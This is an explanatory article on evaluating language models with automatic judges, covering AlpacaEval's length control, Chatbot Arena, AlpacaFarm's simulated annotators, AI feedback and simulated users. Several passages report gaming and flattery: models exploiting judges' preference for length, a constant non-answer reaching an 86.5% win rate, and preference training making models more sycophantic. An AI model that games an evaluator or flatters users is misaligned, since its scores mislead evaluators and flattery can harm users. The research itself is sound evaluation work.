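Suppose a model's answer to one instruction is somewhat worse than the reference but much longer, so the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.61. The raw probability of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.61) = logistic(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the answer appeared better than the reference only because of its length.

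The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 40% against B, B scores 60% against A. AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of each instruction once, using all models, and fits the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model does not change older scores.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives each model's win rate with the concise prompt, then with the detailed one, and the gain in percentage points in brackets.

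| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 (+41.4) | 41.9 to 51.6 (+9.7) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 (+10.9) | 23.0 to 23.2 (+0.2) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 (+13.8) | 21.6 to 33.8 (+12.2) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 (+15.2) | 18.2 to 30.3 (+12.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 (+5.4) | 15.8 to 22.0 (+6.2) |

The average variation relative to the size of the scores fell from 25% to 10%. The improvement in percentage points differed between models. Length control almost removed the effect for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, compared with 15 before. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out useful information.

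Controlling for length also changed the order of the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. Several preference-trained open models fell eight places, including one whose answers averaged 2,616 characters. Dubois and colleagues saw this as consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

### What length control does not fix

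The regression treats the whole effect of length as bias. If a longer answer wins because it contains more information, the length control removes that advantage too. The regression also has to estimate the effect of length from how length differences vary between instructions. If a model's answers are always much longer than the reference's, the length term is nearly constant and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality.

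*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study by researchers at Meta and New York University, showed that answer length can still affect the length-controlled win rate. For a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits, changing only the limit moved this win rate between 23% and 29%. The researchers argue that the right length for many answers depends on context. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, might call for two sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. They proposed stating a word limit in each instruction and counting any longer answer as a loss. Under that rule, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time.

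Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same text in response to every question. The text answered none of them, yet it got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified model had 57.5%.

### Chatbot Arena as the yardstick

The main evidence that length control brings AlpacaEval closer to human judgement is a higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues called the Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may also respond to surface features and overlook factual errors.

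*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test many private variants on the Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, and training on such data raised scores on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards of this kind measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions.

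These problems probably had little effect on the 0.98 correlation. Private testing can move a company's model up a few places, but the 38 models ranged from early open chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo, and misplacing a few of them hardly changes a correlation over such a wide range. For the same reason, the correlation is little help in choosing between two models of similar quality. It also cannot reveal a bias shared by the Arena's voters and GPT-4 Turbo, such as one toward a confident style.

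The 0.98 correlation also dates from early 2024. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 newer models on Arena-Hard, which, like AlpacaEval, compares every model with one fixed reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with the Arena's, so the two agreed on the order of about 74% of pairs of models. The statistic, test and judge all differ from those behind the 0.98, but the result is a reason not to assume that the earlier agreement still holds.

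### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval remains common in research on training methods. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, chose it as one of three benchmarks because so many post-training papers use it. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. The 805 instructions have also become a convenient source of data for other fields. For example, *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) uses verdicts on 12 models to test a statistical method.

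AlpacaEval's standard reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from November 2023 and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that very strong and very weak references both give poorer rankings, because too many comparisons end the same way for every model. They saw the same pattern on AlpacaEval's instructions. The *alpaca eval* benchmark in EvalScope, a software toolkit for testing models, keeps the GPT-4 Turbo judge and reference but supports only the raw win rate, so its scores are not comparable with length-controlled ones.

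Newer judges can replace the old one without changing the broad ranking. Ayyagari kept the GPT-4 Turbo reference answers and had four Gemini and Claude models judge ten more recent systems, using raw win rates. The judges' rankings agreed closely, with Kendall correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers ten times at temperature 0, two runs differed on 5.3% of comparisons on average, but the top model and the members of the top three and top five never changed. But about half of the adjacent pairs of systems on the study's leaderboards were too close to separate statistically, mainly because the number of test instructions is limited.

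AlpacaEval's maintainers recommend it for quick checks during development but advise against using it to decide whether to release a model. They warn that the instructions may not represent advanced uses, that the judge gives more weight to style than to factual accuracy, and that the test does not measure safety. AlpacaFarm was also originally meant for comparing training methods quickly, but rival methods often produce models of nearly equal quality, and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions may be too few to tell such models apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a model that wins 55% of the comparisons on which two models differ takes about 1,140 instructions with a typical reference model, or 930 if the analysis also uses the margin of each win.

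## Can simulated raters stand in for people? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

Whether simulated raters can replace people depends on the task. A developer may want them to predict which answer a particular person will choose, rank training methods in the order that people would, or produce labels good enough to train a model that people like. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Dubois and colleagues designed AlpacaFarm to rank methods, but they also tested whether people would like a model trained in simulation, without retraining it on human labels.

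### Training on simulated labels

Human raters compared each model's answers with Davinci003's. PPO trained on labels from the noisy pool of 13 annotators won 43% of the time, no better than the SFT model it started from (44%). PPO trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. With human labels, PPO won 55% and best-of-16 won 51%. If these figures are as precise as AlpacaFarm's other human win rates, the difference between any two has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 7-point lead of PPO trained on GPT-4 labels over PPO trained on the noisy pool is then fairly secure, but the further 5-point lead from human labels is less certain.

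The simulator that better reproduced human training behavior therefore trained the worse model. Much of the difference comes from the coin tosses, which replace half of the 10,000 labels. If a developer could identify and discard them, 5,000 informative labels would remain. But the reward model has to learn from all the labels alike, which loses at least half of the remaining information. When the pool's real preference changes, the probability of a noisy label changes only half as much. The information in a label depends on the square of that change, so the noisy set is worth at most 2,500 clean labels. Training a reward model on so little information makes overoptimization more likely, which is useful for studying the problem but harmful when a developer wants a good model.

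Besides the noise, the pool also differed in its judges, some of which ran on ChatGPT and Davinci003. AlpacaFarm does not report human ratings of a model trained on the pool without noise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the weaker judges.

The 43% is also evidence that a model's simulated win rate is a poor guide to how people will rate that model. Simulated annotators gave PPO trained on their own labels a win rate 10 points above the SFT model's, but people saw no improvement. AlpacaFarm still correctly predicted that PPO works as a method, since PPO gained 11 points when the team trained it on human labels.

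### AI feedback as a goal in itself

Developers who train on AI feedback want the best labels they can get, including labels better than a crowdworker's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a relatively harmless assistant using a short list of written principles in place of human labels for harms. They wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. Written principles also made the model's rules easier to inspect and removed the need for new human labels whenever the objective changed. Unlike *AlpacaFarm*, *Constitutional AI* had no reason to add noise to its labels.

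Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers may improve a model as much as AI feedback does, and it is simpler. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular training pipelines took their example answers from GPT-3.5 but their preferences from the stronger GPT-4. They fine-tuned several base models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of their prompts, then used the rest for DPO with GPT-4's preferences. This raised win rates by more than 10 points for most base models. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without preferences, did at least as well for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing. Results with Claude were similar.

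They suggest that imitating the teacher may work better because preferences between the student's answers can only steer the student towards the best of what it already produces. They illustrate this with 100 imaginary answers ranked by quality, where the teacher's answers center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th.

AlpacaFarm had the same mismatch, since its SFT model learned from Davinci003's answers and the more successful simulated labels came from GPT-4. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers might have produced some or all of the improvement from 44% to 50%, but Dubois and colleagues did not try it. Sharma and colleagues scored their models with AlpacaEval, using the same model as trainer and judge, so their result does not show what people would prefer. They also warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people find it much easier to choose a good answer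 than to write one.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did use human judges, who preferred models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback at similar rates on three text-generation tasks. AI feedback still helped when the labeler was the same size as the model being trained, and even when it was the same model. This is better evidence for AI feedback than AlpacaFarm's 50% against 55%, but neither result shows how the two kinds of feedback compare on the harder tasks models now perform.

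### The need for a stronger judge

Dubois and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their validation. Every model they trained started from LLaMA 7B, the instructions were simple and single-turn, and the few human raters may not represent people in general. Hyperparameters needed retuning for human labels, and the simulated judges favored text from the model they were built on. The team warned that the judges might also have undiscovered biases.

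The AlpacaFarm team did not expect the choice of base model, instructions and raters to matter much. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4's feedback helped their Llama 7B model far less than their other models. When they swapped preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, Mistral won 68.5% of its comparisons with Llama's data and 71.1% with its own. Llama won 47.6% with Mistral's data and 45.0% with its own. How much a model gains from preference data therefore seems to depend heavily on the model itself, and a ranking of methods on one base model might not hold on another.

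AlpacaFarm also assumes access to a judge much more powerful than the model in training. Academic researchers usually have one, but a company training the world's strongest model does not. The company can compare methods on a smaller model, but AlpacaFarm did not test whether the ranking stays the same at full size. The company can also use a judge as strong as the new model. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such a judge can provide useful training labels, but not that it can predict how methods will rank with human labels. A judge built from the same model may also share its mistakes and favor its style. Developers of the strongest models therefore have the most reason to check simulated rankings with people, although AlpacaFarm's evidence comes from much weaker models.

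### 530 people and their simulated counterparts

In May 2026, Kirk, Liu and colleagues published *PRISM-X*, a much larger comparison of people with simulated raters. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. Participants did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

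One model was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained two versions of it with DPO on the earlier human ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one adapted to each person. The fourth was a Llama model whose prompt described the user. People liked the personalized DPO model best, followed by the pooled DPO model, the ordinary model and the prompted one.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and written descriptions of their values and how they wanted AI to behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them. To set a ceiling for accuracy, the researchers measured how well each person's ranking matched the scores that person gave the models in the same session.

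| Measure | People | GPT-4o reading real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's favorite model (chance: 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Average Kendall correlation with the person's ranking | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Model shown first ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Model shown last ranked best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

A Kendall correlation of 0.11 means that GPT-4o put only about 55% of pairs of models in the same order as the person it was playing. Yet GPT-4o's rankings, taken together, gave estimates of the four models' overall strengths that correlated with the human ones at 0.98 when it held its own conversations and at 0.99 when it read real ones. When it read real conversations, GPT-4o reversed the top two models, but people's rankings did not clearly separate those two either.

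These results are compatible because a simulator can match people's average preferences without predicting each person's preference. Suppose that 60% of people prefer model A to model B, and the simulator picks A at random 60% of the time. It reproduces the overall result but agrees with individuals only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Position bias also had little effect on the overall ranking because the researchers shuffled the order of the models.

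GPT-4o was a poor substitute for human users in conversation. It drifted towards familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Conversations varied far more between people than between their simulated counterparts, especially on emotional wellbeing. People's messages averaged 7.3 on a ten-point scale of naturalness, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also flattered the models much more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy against 1.2 for people. Flattery from human users led to more flattery from the model in the next turn, but flattery from simulated users led to slightly less, so a simulated test can change the behavior it is meant to measure.

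PRISM-X supports AlpacaFarm's claim that simulated judges can rank models much as people do, and extends it to conversations of several turns. It does not test whether training on simulated labels predicts the results of training on human labels, since both DPO models were trained on human ratings. Four models are also a small sample. The poor individual results don't contradict AlpacaFarm's agreement rate of 65%, which measured agreement with a majority of raters rather than a particular person. Kirk and colleagues describe their role-playing method as relatively naive, and more advanced simulators may do better.

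*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also supports the use of automatic judges, on a smaller scale. People and a language-model judge agreed on which model was better in all six comparisons of trained models, but some of these were against models trained on random labels, which are easy to beat.

Newer models also match group averages better than individual ratings. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2026) compared six models with 321 Japanese high-school students who had rated feedback on their biology answers. GPT-5's average scores for different kinds of feedback had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the students' averages. Correlations for individual ratings were often around 0.1, but showing the model six earlier ratings by the same student raised them to as much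 as 0.48. Describing the person in more detail did not reliably help. Adding personality traits to the prompt raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's group-level correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.53 to 0.10.

### Do people's choices reflect settled preferences?

All these comparisons take human choices as the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many of those choices do not express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently months later. People also form judgments on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

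Ghafouri and colleagues found raters contradicting themselves in two datasets. In PRISM, the source of the earlier ratings in Kirk's experiment, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, which collects ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

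If they are right, agreement with people is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simulator may be reproducing accidental effects of wording and presentation. AlpacaFarm's raters could not declare a tie, even though some pairs of answers differed only in punctuation. Its simulated noise also favors neither answer, so it cannot reproduce inconsistency that pushes judgments in one direction.

A defender of AlpacaFarm can reply that it was meant to predict what happens when a developer trains on human labels, so if those labels include arbitrary choices, a good simulator should include them too. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A. Much of their evidence concerns scores, which can change by 15 points without changing which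 of two answers a person prefers.

If simulated raters agree with people, they can predict which method will win, but not whether that method is better for users. Kirk and colleagues found that training on human preferences made models more sycophantic, and that both people and simulated users tended to rank sycophantic models higher. Both were therefore rewarding a trait that may harm users in the long run.

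### What adequate validation requires

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine when behavioral scientists can use language models in place of participants. They argue that high agreement with people in one setting does not justify replacing them in another. Replacement would be justified if two conditions were met. The model must not have seen the test material or similar material in training, which outsiders cannot check for most commercial models. Its errors must also not change the estimate of interest. In one simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate still biased an estimate by about 30%.

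For two systems A and B, the second condition comes down to simple arithmetic:

simulated gap = human gap + (judge's error on A − judge's error on B)

where the error is the simulated win rate minus the human one. AlpacaFarm's own results show why this matters. For the systems that the AlpacaFarm team did not train on preferences, only the judge differs between the two win rates, so subtracting one from the other gives the error directly. It ranges from −8.1 points for Davinci001 to +9.2 for GPT-4. For SFT 52k it is −1.5 and for SFT 10k −7.6, a difference of 6.1 points, which turns SFT 52k's human deficit of 3.6 into a simulated lead of 2.5. Sampling error accounts for some of this, but a judge whose errors vary so much between systems can only rank systems that are far apart.

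Hullman and colleagues consider it safer to use simulation to choose promising experiments and then run those with people. AlpacaFarm recommended much the same. Even this use can produce false positives. In a replication of 156 psychology and management studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A researcher who tests many variants of a training method in simulation could likewise select one that has no real advantage.

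Statistical calibration is a more rigorous alternative. People judge a random subset of the cases, and the researcher uses that subset to correct the simulated average:

corrected win rate = simulated rate on all cases − (simulated rate on the subset − human rate on the subset)

This correction removes the judge's average bias without assuming that the judge is accurate, but it may save little human work. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. The correction applies only to evaluating finished models, so it cannot show how a method would have performed if it had trained on human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to training, combining a small set of human labels with a larger set of possibly biased AI labels.

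### A simulator in current use

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026), relied on a different kind of simulator. It aimed to reduce the number of human choices that RLHF needs. Its method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, instead of collecting all the choices first. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and the method requests a choice between the two for which the predictions of 100 versions of the reward model differ most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched standard RLHF with 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that the reduction would be a thousandfold at a million choices.

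All of these choices were simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores both answers, converts the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and uses that probability to draw the choice at random. Its choices vary when two answers are close in score and are almost constant when one is much better, whereas AlpacaFarm's noise reverses a quarter of the labels in both cases. But because every choice comes from one fixed set of scores, the simulator doesn't model disagreement between raters and isn't affected by the order of the answers.

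The simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in training, and the researchers hope its complexity will make the results more likely to hold for people. But it also judges the final models, so an answer that exploits its mistakes would count as an improvement. The new method may be especially sensitive to differences between simulated and real raters, because it selects pairs where a choice should be informative, and people may choose less consistently than the simulator on some of those pairs.

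Testing the new method with human raters looks affordable. At AlpacaFarm's rate of $300 per 1,000 labels, 20,000 choices would cost about $6,000, although raters would have to work in about 300 successive batches while the model trained. The 200,000 labels for the standard method would cost another $60,000.
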